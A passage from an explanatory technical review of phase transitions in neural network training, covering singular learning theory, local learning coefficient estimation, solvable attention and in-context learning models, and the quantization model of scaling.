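4. The total is 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε. When ε is small, the first term dominates, so λ = 1/4.

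Cutting the tolerance from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred million makes the disc 10,000 times smaller, but the area around the cross shrinks only about tenfold, from 0.76 to 0.08. Both losses have two parameters, but near its centre the cross has the complexity of a regular model with half a parameter.

### Free energy and the crossing point

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible weight settings. After *n* examples, it multiplies each setting's probability by exp(−*n* × average loss) and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. A region of settings can hold a large share of the posterior either because its best setting has a very low loss or because many of its settings have a fairly low loss.

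The free energy *F* of a region is minus the logarithm of its total probability before rescaling, so the region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. For large *n*, Watanabe showed that

*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the average loss per example at the region's best setting, λ is the LLC there, and log is the natural logarithm. The first term, *nL*, is the total loss on the data. The second, λ log *n*, is a penalty for complexity. It arises because settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/*n* lose nearly all their probability, which leaves a volume of about *V*(1/*n*). That volume is proportional to *n*^(−λ), so its negative logarithm is λ log *n* plus a constant. The formula omits constants and terms that grow more slowly than log *n*.

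Suppose a network can solve a task in two ways. Solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 30. Their free energies are equal when

0.10*n* + 10 log *n* = 0.09*n* + 30 log *n*

which simplifies to *n* / log *n* = 2,000, or *n* ≈ 19,800.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 1,176 | A |
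| 19,800 | 2,079 | 2,079 | neither |
| 30,000 | 3,103 | 3,009 | B |

The change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. If the omitted terms are equal, A is about 1,100 times as probable as B at 19,000 examples, and B is about 1,500 times as probable as A at 20,600. An increase in data of about 8% thus moves almost all the probability from A to B, although neither solution has changed.

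If B's loss is 0.095, the gap between the losses halves and the condition becomes *n* / log *n* = 4,000. The crossing moves to about 42,600 examples, more than twice as many as before. Halving the difference in λ while keeping the original losses moves the crossing to about 9,100 examples.

The theory could therefore provide a map with the number of examples on one axis and the loss gap on the other. The boundary is the curve where *n* / log *n* equals the difference in λ divided by the loss gap. An experimenter may be able to control the gap through the data. If B does better only on a pattern that occurs in 10% of the examples, reducing that to 5% roughly halves the gap, though λ may change too because it depends on the data.

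To draw the boundary in advance, a forecaster needs to know the loss and λ of solution B before any network has reached it. Forecasting across scales also requires a rule for how both change with model size, which does not appear in the formula. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) derived such a rule for λ in one case, a two-layer network that learns clock arithmetic. With *K* hidden neurons and a clock of *p* hours, a typical generalising solution has λ = *K*(3*p* − 1)/2. For *p* = 53, doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 neurons raises λ from about 40,000 to about 81,000. Estimates of λ from trained networks also rose in proportion to width, but Cullen and colleagues caution that trained networks may reach special solutions with a lower λ than this rule gives.

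The calculation also requires the two solutions to differ in loss, so the two-term formula can't locate a transition between solutions that fit the data equally well. For large *n*, the posterior favours whichever of these solutions has the lower λ, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) uses to compare algorithms with equal loss. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes transitions of this kind, in which complexity falls and the smaller terms of the free energy determine the outcome. Grokking may be an example, since Cullen and colleagues found that the LLC fell as test accuracy rose.

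### Estimating the LLC of a trained network

Nobody can measure the low-loss volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead estimate λ by disturbing the weights and recording how much the loss rises:

1. Start from the trained weights and record their loss.
2. Take many small steps, each of which combines a move that lowers the loss on a random batch, some random noise, and a pull back towards the starting point. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.
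3. Average the loss over the steps, discarding the earliest ones.
4. Subtract the original loss, multiply by *n* and divide by log *n*.

For example, if the average loss on 10,000 examples is 0.02 higher than at the starting point, the estimate is 10,000 × 0.02 / 9.21, or about 22. A solution whose loss rises by only 0.01 gets an estimate half as large. The method uses only the training data, and researchers do not need to know what the network has learned.

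Lau and colleagues checked the estimates in deep linear networks, which only multiply and add, because mathematicians have derived the exact λ for them. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. They also tested an image classifier, but no exact values are known for it, so they could only compare estimates with one another. Higher learning rates (larger training steps), smaller batches and greater momentum all led to a lower LLC and better test accuracy.

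The estimator can also be inaccurate in simple models. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) applied it to polynomials, which are regular, so λ should be half the number of coefficients, but the estimates were lower. The paper suggests that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes different polynomials equivalent. But two different polynomials cannot agree on an entire interval, so it is more likely that some changes to the coefficients barely affect the loss and the estimator treats them as having no effect. Language models probably have many such nearly flat directions too, which is a reason to rely on changes in the LLC more than on its absolute value.

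### Pentagons and hexagons in a toy model

The most complete test of the theory uses the toy model of superposition, a small network that researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022. Superposition means storing more features than a network has dimensions. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a version that receives six numbers, only one of which is non-zero at a time. The network compresses them into two and is trained to reconstruct the original six.

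Each input has two weights, which can be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface. In the solutions that matter here, the tips of the arrows form regular polygons. A pentagon represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six. Chen and colleagues calculated the exact loss and λ of both:

| Solution | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

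In the pentagon, the unused arrow's two coordinates and an associated bias can vary without affecting the loss. The hexagon fixes these three parameters, each of which adds 1/2 to λ, so its λ is 3/2 higher.

With these values, the two-term formula predicts the crossing at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also included the constant terms and predicted about 600. They then sampled from the posterior at a range of dataset sizes, with ten datasets per size, and sorted the samples by polygon. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples.

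In this case, a calculation from the geometry of the solutions located a transition. But Chen and colleagues already knew which solutions were competing, and the constant terms changed the prediction by about a third. For a language model, researchers have neither a list of the possible solutions nor a way to calculate those terms.

The pentagon-to-hexagon switch is a Bayesian transition, in which posterior probability shifts from one solution to another as the number of examples grows. Chen and colleagues distinguish it from a dynamical transition, in which a single network leaves one solution and settles near another as the number of training steps grows.

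Chen and colleagues studied dynamical transitions by training networks on 1,000 examples with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard batch-by-batch training method. The loss stayed level for long periods, then dropped suddenly. The losses at these plateaus matched those calculated for known polygons, and the LLC rose as the loss fell. Some networks passed through several versions of a square before reaching a pentagon.

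None of the training runs moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the posterior favours the hexagon at 1,000 examples. The theory located this transition well, but nobody has observed it in training. Chen and colleagues note that it may just be very unlikely at any given step. More generally, a Bayesian transition need not occur in training if the two solutions are far apart or separated by parameter values with a high loss.

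Chen and colleagues propose the converse instead, that every dynamical transition has a corresponding Bayesian one between the same two solutions. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Their analysis supported it for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two.

Saddle-to-saddle dynamics could also explain the pattern of falling loss and rising complexity. Barez and colleagues describe these dynamics as training that alternates between slow improvement and rapid drops in loss. A saddle is a point where the loss is level but slopes down in some directions, so training slows near it and speeds up once the network moves in one of those directions. Researchers had already found this kind of progression towards more complex solutions in linear networks, without invoking a posterior. The polygons' loss curves alone are not enough to determine which explanation is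 right.

### The hope of catching dangerous capabilities as they form

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) launched a research programme based on singular learning theory. The programme aims to develop tools for "detecting, locating, interpreting, and preventing the sudden onset of (dangerous) capabilities", according to its summary, *Developmental Interpretability*. The reasoning is that developers can track and extrapolate a capability that grows gradually, but will miss one that depends on a structure that forms abruptly between two rounds of testing. If the important structures form in transitions, researchers could find those transitions and examine the model there.

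Unlike forecasts based on fine-tuning, the LLC does not require a developer to choose an ability in advance. Researchers can estimate it on any checkpoint, and some have since tracked it through the training of small language models. But a rise in the LLC shows only that the solution has become more complex, not which ability is new or whether it is dangerous. The rise may also come too late to give any warning, since the LLC changes as the structure forms.

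*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) raises a more specific safety concern about the trade between loss and complexity. The posterior may favour a simple solution that does not do what the developer intended over a more complex one that does. If these were solutions A and B in the worked example, this would happen with fewer than 19,800 examples, even though the training data correctly reward B. A developer who could estimate this crossing point would know whether more data might fix the problem. The concern remains theoretical because Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues do not measure the two solutions in a real model.

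The programme also depends on how common transitions are, and researchers have not established this for large networks. *Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (2026) describes a search for them in posteriors sampled from several small networks. If two solutions compete, the losses of the sampled weights should form two peaks. The search found no evidence of a transition on the tasks and architectures tested, though the method would have blurred very narrow peaks.

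### Gradient descent does not sample from the posterior

The main objection to the programme is that the mathematics describes Bayesian inference, while developers train networks by gradient descent. The posterior covers every possible weight setting, including those that training could never reach, whereas SGD follows a single path from a random starting point. The crossing also depends on the number of examples, but a network may pass through many solutions while training repeatedly on the same data.

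Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD doesn't necessarily find the weights that are most probable under the posterior. To apply the theory to training, they adopt the hypothesis that at each step SGD tends towards weights similar to those that are probable under a posterior for some number of examples, and that this number increases as training proceeds. Without a formula linking steps to examples, the hypothesis gives at most the order of the transitions, not the step at which each occurs.

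*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) gave an early reply to the objection. With a constant learning rate, the randomness of the batches keeps the weights moving around a minimum, and their long-run distribution can approximate a posterior. However, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) point out in *Almost Bayesian* that this result assumes bowl-shaped minima, the assumption that fails in neural networks.

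Hennick and De Baerdemacker model late training as diffusion through a porous material, where some regions are harder to reach than others. In their theory, SGD settles into a version of the posterior adjusted for how accessible each region is. They tested this by training many identical small networks on a simple classification task and clustering the solutions. SGD ended in one cluster more often than the posterior implied, but after the adjustment the two distributions almost matched. The adjustment depends on a length scale that they chose by comparing theory with results, so the close match is weaker evidence than a match predicted in advance. The theory does not fully cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight and are common in language-model training.

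Larsson (2026) answers the objection more rigorously in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, which studies training with random noise and a very small learning rate, starting from weights that already have zero loss. The results suggest that the weights drift towards solutions with a lower LLC, and that the pull grows without limit as they approach. For example, the zero-loss weights of the toy loss *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ form a cross. Away from its centre, the LLC is 1/2 on the arm where *w*₁ = 0 and 1/4 on the arm where *w*₂ = 0. Weights that start on the first arm wander until they reach the second and then stay on it.

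This would explain why SGD finds simple solutions, without requiring that SGD sample from a posterior. Larsson has not yet proved that the weights follow the limiting motion the theorem describes. The analysis also assumes noise of equal strength in all directions and a smooth type of loss that excludes some common networks. Most importantly for forecasting, it covers only movement among solutions with equal loss, so it does not show when a network will move from a simple solution to a more complex and accurate one, as in the worked example.

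### How long a transition takes

Even if the posterior correctly identifies the next solution, a forecaster still has to estimate when a network will reach it. Cullen and colleagues treat which solution comes next and when the network reaches it as separate questions, and use singular learning theory only for the first. For the second, researchers have borrowed the Arrhenius law from chemistry. Under this law, molecules must cross an energy barrier to react, and the average waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the temperature.

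Lakkapragada tested whether the time a network takes to complete a transition depends in a similar way on the change in free energy. Of 500 small networks trained on clock arithmetic, 168 grokked. Among these, the relationship was in the expected direction, but the fit was weak. In a second experiment, with 60 toy models of superposition, the trend was in the opposite direction, but using a different method to detect transitions reversed it. Lakkapragada considers the second experiment inconclusive.

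A weak result is unsurprising, because the Arrhenius law concerns the barrier between two states, and Lakkapragada measured the difference between the states, which does not determine the height of the barrier. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating the barrier as future work. The test also used the free energy after each transition, which a forecaster would not have before the transition, and it left out the 332 networks that did not grok.

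Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the barrier idea more directly. They used linear networks with 170 parameters and two features to learn. A strong penalty on large weights made a network learn only one feature. They then relaxed the penalty so that learning both became the better solution. The network continued with only one feature for about 5,500 passes through the data, then suddenly learned the other. Networks that started from random weights needed only about ten passes.

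In this setting, the learning rate divided by the batch size acts as the temperature. Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate tenfold and found that the logarithm of the escape time followed the predicted straight line almost perfectly (R² = 0.991). Someone could therefore measure a few quick escapes at high learning rates and estimate how long the same network would stay stuck at a lower one.

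Predicting the delay from the loss surface alone would be much harder. The lowest barrier that Ersoy and Wiesner calculated was about 0.003, but the escape times implied an effective barrier of about 0.15, fifty times higher. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the weights can move. Because the waiting time depends exponentially on the barrier, a forecast based on the calculated value would predict far too short a delay. They expect deeper networks to have higher barriers and longer delays, but they measured escape times at only one depth.

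## Solvable models that calculate where a transition falls

Chen and colleagues could calculate where the hexagon overtakes the pentagon because they knew both solutions exactly. Other researchers have made similar calculations for tasks closer to what language models do, such as copying a token or working out a rule from the prompt. They calculate where a transition should occur, then train networks to see whether it occurs there.

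### Copying the previous token

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, calculated how much data a network needs to form a previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit. Their network has a single attention layer. It trains on sequences of random tokens, and at every position it has to output the previous token.

An attention pattern specifies how much each position attends to every position, including itself, so the pattern for a 25-token sequence has 625 entries. Lavie and colleagues used the symmetry of the task to reduce these to two order parameters. One measures the strength of uniform attention across the whole sequence, and the other measures the strength of attention to the previous token. Uniform attention captures which tokens are common in the sequence but not their order, so only attention to the previous token solves the task.

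Much like the free-energy argument, the theory then balances accuracy against a penalty on large weights, which comes from the prior. More data makes patterns that predict the right tokens more probable. Lavie and colleagues calculated which pattern has the highest posterior probability for each number of training sequences.

The answer depends on how the network converts attention scores into attention weights. Ordinary transformers use softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights add up to 1. Linear attention, a simplification common in theoretical work, uses the scores directly.

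With softmax, attention stays almost evenly spread until the network has about 300 training sequences, then jumps to the previous token. A rough calculation helps to explain the jump. In a sequence of 25 tokens, equal attention gives each token a weight of 4%. If the previous token's score exceeds the others by 1, its weight rises only to 10%, compared with 46% for an advantage of 3 and 86% for an advantage of 5. The penalty grows with the square of the advantage, from 1 to 9 to 25. A small advantage therefore adds to the penalty but barely improves the predictions, so the network does better with either almost no advantage or a large one.

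Linear attention changes more gradually. The network first ignores the sequence, then attends to all of it equally, and finally shifts towards the previous token. Lavie and colleagues calculated that equal attention begins at about 23 sequences and the shift towards the previous token at around 322. Their description of the experiments puts the first change nearer 100 sequences, so calculation and experiment agree less closely there.

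Lavie and colleagues tested the theory by sampling from the posterior with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics and by training networks with Adam. For softmax attention, the two methods gave almost identical results, and both showed a jump where the theory predicted. The predicted boundary also matched the drop in loss when they varied the sequence length and the number of distinct tokens. For linear attention, both methods followed the theory closely, except that the sampled networks deviated from it during the shift to copying. Every softmax run reached the best solution, but for linear networks trained with Adam, they reported only the runs that did, so some others may have settled in worse solutions.

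The match with Adam matters because here a calculation about the posterior located a change that ordinary training produces, whereas the pentagon-to-hexagon switch never appeared in training. However, the network was very small.

### Jumps, gradual onsets and warning signs

Physicists call a jump like the softmax one, or like the melting of ice, a first-order transition. In a second-order transition, the order parameter grows continuously from zero, as magnetism does when hot iron cools past a critical temperature. The onset of equal attention in the linear network is second-order. The network's later shift to copying is a crossover, a rapid change that stays smooth however large the system is.

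Landau theory, a standard method in physics, describes these cases with a curve of how unfavourable each value of the order parameter is. The system settles at the lowest point. At a first-order transition, the curve has two valleys, and the system switches when the second becomes deeper than the first. At a second-order transition, a single valley flattens and its lowest point moves away from zero.

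A simple curve for the second-order case is *rm*²/2 + *m*⁴/4, where *m* is the order parameter and *r* falls as the control variable changes. While *r* is positive, the lowest point is at *m* = 0. When *r* is −0.01, the lowest points are at *m* = ±0.1, and when *r* is −0.04, they are at ±0.2.

The flattening gives advance warning because the variance of random fluctuations in *m* is proportional to 1/*r*. It grows tenfold as *r* falls from 0.1 to 0.01, before the transition at zero. A first-order transition may not give this warning, because the valley the system occupies can stay steep until the other becomes deeper. Lavie and colleagues conclude that the onset of copying in softmax attention is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities".

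This conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because their formula predicts the jump without a warning sign. At leading order, the required number of sequences grows as *L*(log *L*)², where *L* is the sequence length, so going from 25 to 50 tokens nearly triples it. Their control variable is also dataset size, which varies between networks rather than within a training run, so copying may still develop gradually over the steps of one run. In Howe's runs, the previous-token head did give early warning of the full copying ability.

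### When memorising gives way to generalising

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated how many tasks a network must see before it can solve new ones from examples in the prompt. Each prompt contains example inputs of *d* numbers with their outputs, followed by an input whose output the network must predict. Each output is a weighted sum of the input's *d* numbers, plus noise. The task is the list of *d* weights, and *d* is the task dimension. The training prompts reuse *k* different tasks.

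Lu and colleagues measured generalisation by subtracting the network's error on training tasks from its error on new tasks. If the outputs have no noise and the prompts and dataset are large enough, this gap is 1 − *k*/*d* when the number of training tasks, *k*, is less than the task dimension, *d*, and zero otherwise. A network that always answers zero has an error of 1. With a task dimension of 100, the gap is 0.75 for 25 training tasks, 0.5 for 50 and zero for 100 or more.

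The threshold has a geometric explanation. Two tasks in three-dimensional space span at most a plane, and 25 tasks in 100 dimensions leave 75% of the directions uncovered. The gap equals this uncovered share. Once there are as many tasks as dimensions, the tasks cover every direction, and the network can learn a procedure that works for any task. The slope of the gap changes abruptly at this point, though the gap itself doesn't jump. With shorter prompts, the bend is rounded and the gap shrinks gradually beyond it.

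For comparison, Lu and colleagues calculated the gap for an ideal memoriser, which treats every new task as one of the training tasks. The number of training tasks it would need to do well on new tasks grows exponentially with the dimension. The linear network needs far fewer, so it has learned more than a list of tasks.

They also trained transformers with two softmax attention layers on tasks of 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The three curves nearly coincided when plotted against *k*/*d*, so the threshold scaled with task dimension as the theory predicts, even in this more realistic network. However, the gap approached zero at somewhat fewer than *d* tasks, which means the theory did not predict the threshold's exact position. The theory also can't explain why Raventós and colleagues' threshold rose with model size, because it fixes the number of parameters at about *d*² and has no separate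 variable for network size.

The tasks in this model are spread equally across all directions, whereas real tasks have more structure. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the calculation to structured tasks. The threshold becomes the number of directions the training tasks can span, so if 80-dimensional tasks all lie within 40 directions, it falls from 80 tasks to 40. The choice of test tasks does not change this threshold.

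The test tasks do affect how useful the transition is. In the noise-free limit, a network trained within those 40 directions still has an error of 0.5 on tasks drawn equally from all 80, however many training tasks are used. Adding training tasks can even increase the error if the test tasks depend on directions that are weak in the training data. So a forecaster may locate the boundary correctly and still be wrong about performance on a particular kind of task.

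Letey and colleagues derived a measure of the mismatch between training and test tasks to predict this performance. In a two-layer softmax transformer, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with error across test distributions. A much simpler comparison of the training and test distributions achieved 0.96, so the exact theory added little to the ranking in that experiment.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Landau theory of quenched criticality in linear in-context learning*, examined another boundary in the same linear model. As the number of training sequences approaches the number of parameters, about *d*², the error rises to a sharp peak and then falls again, a form of double descent. They traced the peak to the network's extreme sensitivity to which sequences happen to be in the training set. Their order parameter reflects how many directions in parameter space the data leave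 undetermined, and it reaches zero at the peak. The peak is the most conspicuous feature of the error curve, but it does not mark the change between memorising and generalising.

They also found a line at *kd* sequences, which matters when there are fewer tasks than dimensions and the prompts are very long. For example, with 18 tasks in 30 dimensions, the line is at 540 sequences and the error peak is at about 900. Long prompts reveal each task almost exactly, so after the network has seen 540 sequences, more from the same 18 tasks add little information. Simulations in 30 dimensions showed a rapid but smooth change at this line. In the theory, the change is a true transition only if the prompts are infinitely long, so the sharpness of a boundary on this map can depend on prompt length, which isn't on either axis.

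The theory of Lu and colleagues assumes training to convergence on a fixed dataset. They doubt that the error peak would appear in large language models, which rarely train on the same text twice.

### Abrupt skills beneath a smooth loss

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically how abrupt changes can add up to a smooth loss. In this model, knowledge and skills come in indivisible units called quanta, which a network either has or lacks, and networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first.

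Suppose that 60% of examples require skill A, 30% require skill B and 10% require skill C. The loss on an example is 1 until the network learns the relevant skill, and 0 afterwards. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency and A takes 1,000 steps, training proceeds as follows:

| Step | Skill learned | Average loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | A | 0.4 |
| 2,000 | B | 0.1 |
| 6,000 | C | 0 |

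Skill C goes from absent to complete at step 6,000, yet the average loss falls by only 0.1.

Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the *k*th skill is proportional to *k*^−(α+1). After a network learns *n* skills, its remaining loss is then roughly proportional to *n*^−α. If each skill requires the same number of parameters, a network ten times larger learns ten times as many skills, and the loss follows a power law in model size with exponent α. For training steps, the exponent is α/(α+1), because rare skills take longer to learn. The model thus produces both smooth scaling laws and sudden abilities.

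To test this, they created a task called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of zeros and ones. One part of the string identifies a subtask, which specifies three positions in the other part, and the network has to report whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. The data contained 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order from most to least frequent, while the average loss followed a power law. The order was less regular across network sizes than across amounts of data, possibly because random starting weights influenced which subtasks a network learned.

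Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, turned this picture into a forecast. They represent the strength of each skill as the product of two adjustable numbers, as in a network with two layers. When one number grows, it speeds up the growth of the other, which produces a long plateau followed by a steep rise. As a share of its final value, the strength of skill *k* after *T* steps is

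1 / (1 + *c* exp(−*a* *p*ₖ *T*))

where *p*ₖ is the skill's frequency, *c* depends on its initial strength, and *a* depends on the learning rate and on how hard it is for the network to discover the skill. If all skills start equally weak, each is half learned after a time proportional to 1/*p*ₖ, which gives the 1:2:6 spacing in the example above.

Nam and colleagues fitted one constant to a network trained on a single parity task, then used the formula to predict when a two-layer network would learn each of five tasks. The frequency of the *k*th task was proportional to *k*^−1.6, so the fifth task should take about 13 times as long to learn as the first. The predictions matched the learning curves for all five tasks, and extended versions of the model matched the curves for increasing amounts of data and network width. The formula also predicted the timing for a small transformer.

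Unlike the softmax jump, this kind of abrupt change gives advance warning. In the formula, a skill takes about as long to grow from 0.1% to 1% of its final strength as from 1% to 10%. A precise enough measurement of its strength would show steady exponential growth while the network still appeared to lack the skill, but making that measurement requires knowing what the skill is.

The evidence from language models is less clear. Michaud and colleagues examined the loss on individual tokens in Pythia, a family of openly available language models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting most tokens depends on several skills at once. This is compatible with the theory but makes it harder to refute, since enough small jumps can reproduce almost any gradual curve. Finding the individual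 jumps would be better evidence. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that did not show in the average.

A skill's frequency may also not be enough to predict when it appears. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantisation model predicts the scaling exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, so networks learn faster than it predicts. The paper proposes a "Domino" model, in which skills follow one another at roughly equal intervals. In the three-skill example, C would then appear at step 3,000 instead of 6,000. Both models predict the same steps for the first two skills, so a forecaster who had observed only those could not tell when to expect the third.

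### Facts that join up

Skills can also depend on each other. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) studies transformers trained on a formal language, an artificial language with exact rules. It compares learning to percolation, in which separate clusters join into one large cluster as random links accumulate. Here, each new pairing in the training data links an object to a property it can have. With few links, the transformer has only isolated facts. Once most objects and properties belong to one cluster, it can infer pairings absent from its training data.

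If links are random, the large cluster begins to form when the number of links reaches the square root of the number of possible object–property pairs. With 900 objects and 400 properties, the threshold is 600 links. Quadrupling the properties to 1,600 doubles it to 1,200. The model therefore predicts how far the transition should move when the data change, and checking that prediction is a more demanding test of the model than explaining a single jump.

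### The price of exactness

Like the polygon calculation, these calculations depend on knowing the task and its possible solutions in advance. Lavie and colleagues knew that copying required attention to the previous token, and they assumed the network would combine that pattern with equal attention. If training had favoured a third pattern, their two order parameters could have missed it. Nam and colleagues built the correct solution to every parity task into their model, so it only had to learn how strongly to use each one.

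The boundaries are also sharp only in idealised limits. In any finite network, a transition is at least slightly rounded, and Lavie and colleagues could define an exact jump only by letting certain quantities, including the network's width, grow without bound. Width therefore does not appear in their formula for the boundary. They suggest that the formula could become the basis of a scaling law for copying, but someone would first have to work out how the boundary moves with model size.

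The parity models do include size, so in principle they can forecast across scales. If a network of a given size learns 100 skills, one twice as large should learn the next 100. A forecaster needs a ranked list of skills to say which ones those are. Michaud and colleagues tried to extract such a list from a language model by grouping tokens that affect its weights in similar ways. The groups often corresponded to recognisable skills, and their frequencies appeared to follow the expected power law. But this method finds skills the model already has, so it doesn't show which ones a larger model would learn next.

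## In-context learning experiments that vary task diversity, training and model size

Exact calculations require simplified networks. Other researchers train ordinary transformers on artificial tasks many times under different conditions, then work out which algorithm each network uses and chart the results. These charts are the fullest phase diagrams of trained networks so far. Some now have formulas that predict how networks behave under conditions not used to fit the formulas.

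### A threshold in the number of training tasks

Raventós and colleagues used the kind of regression task that Lu and colleagues later analysed, in which the network must infer from the prompt how much weight each input number carries in the output. Each task had eight weights, and each prompt contained up to 16 examples. The researchers lengthened the fixed list of training tasks in steps, up to about a million tasks.

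They compared the transformers with two reference predictors. One averages only the training tasks, giving more influence to those that fit the examples in the prompt. The other can use any set of weights, which it estimates from the examples by ridge regression, a standard fitting method that allows for noise. The first is the best possible predictor on training tasks, and ridge regression is the best possible on new ones.

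Suppose the list contains only "add the first two numbers" and "subtract the second number from the first", and the prompt shows examples of a new task, "double the first number". Every average of the two listed tasks multiplies the first number by 1, so the list predictor can never learn to double it, while ridge regression gets closer with each example.

Training rewards a network only for doing well on the listed tasks, so a perfectly trained network should match the list predictor. The transformers matched it when trained on up to about 64 tasks, but with more tasks they did much better than the list predictor on new tasks and somewhat worse on the listed ones.

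This change in performance was gradual. To locate a threshold, Raventós and colleagues increased the amount of training data while keeping the number of tasks fixed. More data made the transformer less like ridge regression when there were 16,384 tasks or fewer, and more like it when there were 32,768 or more. They infer that the change would become abrupt with unlimited data per task. The threshold was the same whether they doubled the batch size or the number of training steps. In a smaller network, it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks and did not move when they trained the network four times longer.

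The threshold also rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights in a task, from about 16,000 tasks at eight weights each to about 66,000 at 32. For linear attention, Letey and colleagues confirmed an exact boundary at one task per dimension, which would be only eight tasks at eight weights each. The two groups define the boundary differently, so the results don't contradict each other, but the solvable linear-attention model can't be used to predict where this threshold falls. A stronger penalty on large model weights during training lowered the threshold, though it also made the predictions worse.

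### Four algorithms on one map

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) drew a more detailed map in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* by training two-layer transformers on sequences from sets of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains. Each chain had ten states and was defined by a table of 100 probabilities, one for each pair of current and next states. The team generated new sequences at every training step, so a network could memorise the chains but not the sequences.

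They identified four algorithms that a network might use to predict the next state:

- **Single-state retrieval** counts how often each state occurs in the prompt, finds the training chains with similar frequencies, and predicts from their stored tables.
- **Pair retrieval** does the same but counts which state follows which, so it identifies the chain more reliably.
- **Single-state inference** ignores the training chains and predicts each state in proportion to how often it has occurred in the prompt.
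- **Pair inference** looks at what followed earlier occurrences of the current state and predicts in those proportions. An induction head can carry out this algorithm.

For example, after the sequence A B A C A B A, single-state inference gives A a probability of 4/7, because four of the seven states are A. Pair inference gives B about 2/3 and C about 1/3, because B has followed A twice and C has followed A once. Both retrieval algorithms' answers would depend on the stored chains.

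Park and colleagues used two tests to tell the algorithms apart. First, they shuffled the states in the prompt, which leaves the frequencies unchanged but destroys the information about pairs. If the predictions became much worse, the network had been using pairs. Second, they gave the network sequences from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equal number of random chains. They should be closer if the network retrieves stored chains, but not if it infers from the prompt. The results divided the chart of training steps against number of chains into four regions. As a check, the researchers calculated what each algorithm would predict, and the network's predictions agreed with the algorithm assigned to each region.

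These tests use the networks' outputs, but Gibson and colleagues later trained the same kind of network and measured its attention. Attention to the previous state rose sharply when a network started to use pairs. Attention to states that had earlier followed the current state was high only in the pair-inference region. The boundaries on the behavioural map therefore correspond to changes in internal structure.

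Gibson and colleagues also tested the retrieval mechanism by intervening on it. In the pair-retrieval region, the second attention layer averages information from the whole prompt into a single vector that identifies the chain. When they replaced this vector with one from a sequence generated by another chain, the network's predictions followed that other chain. This is much stronger evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm than a match between their outputs.

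The map has a sharp boundary near 64 chains on the task-diversity axis. At 839 training steps, the error on new chains fell slowly as Park and colleagues increased the number of training chains, then dropped abruptly at 64. Above 64, the networks did almost as well on new chains as on training chains. On the training-time axis, a network trained on 128 chains switched to pairs after about 600 steps. The number of training chains had almost no effect on the timing of this switch.

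Prompt length can change which algorithm a single trained network uses. A network trained for long enough on 32 chains relied on pair retrieval for short prompts and moved towards single-state inference for longer ones. Its error on new chains first rose with prompt length and then fell. The error rises because a longer prompt makes retrieval settle on the closest stored chain. With ten states, that chain is usually a worse match for a new chain than the average of all the stored ones. A map made with long prompts, such as the 400-state ones Park and colleagues normally used, may therefore be wrong for short prompts.

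Other choices not shown on the axes also changed the map. With two states instead of ten, the tables were so easy to memorise that pair inference almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. When each token also encoded the move that led to it, the single-state retrieval region disappeared.

### When more training removes the general solution

A network can learn a general solution and later lose it. Singh and colleagues described this pattern, called transient in-context learning, in 2023. Park and colleagues reproduced it in networks trained on roughly 32 to 1,024 chains. With 128 chains, the error on new chains dropped when the induction head formed, then began to rise while the error on the training chains kept falling.

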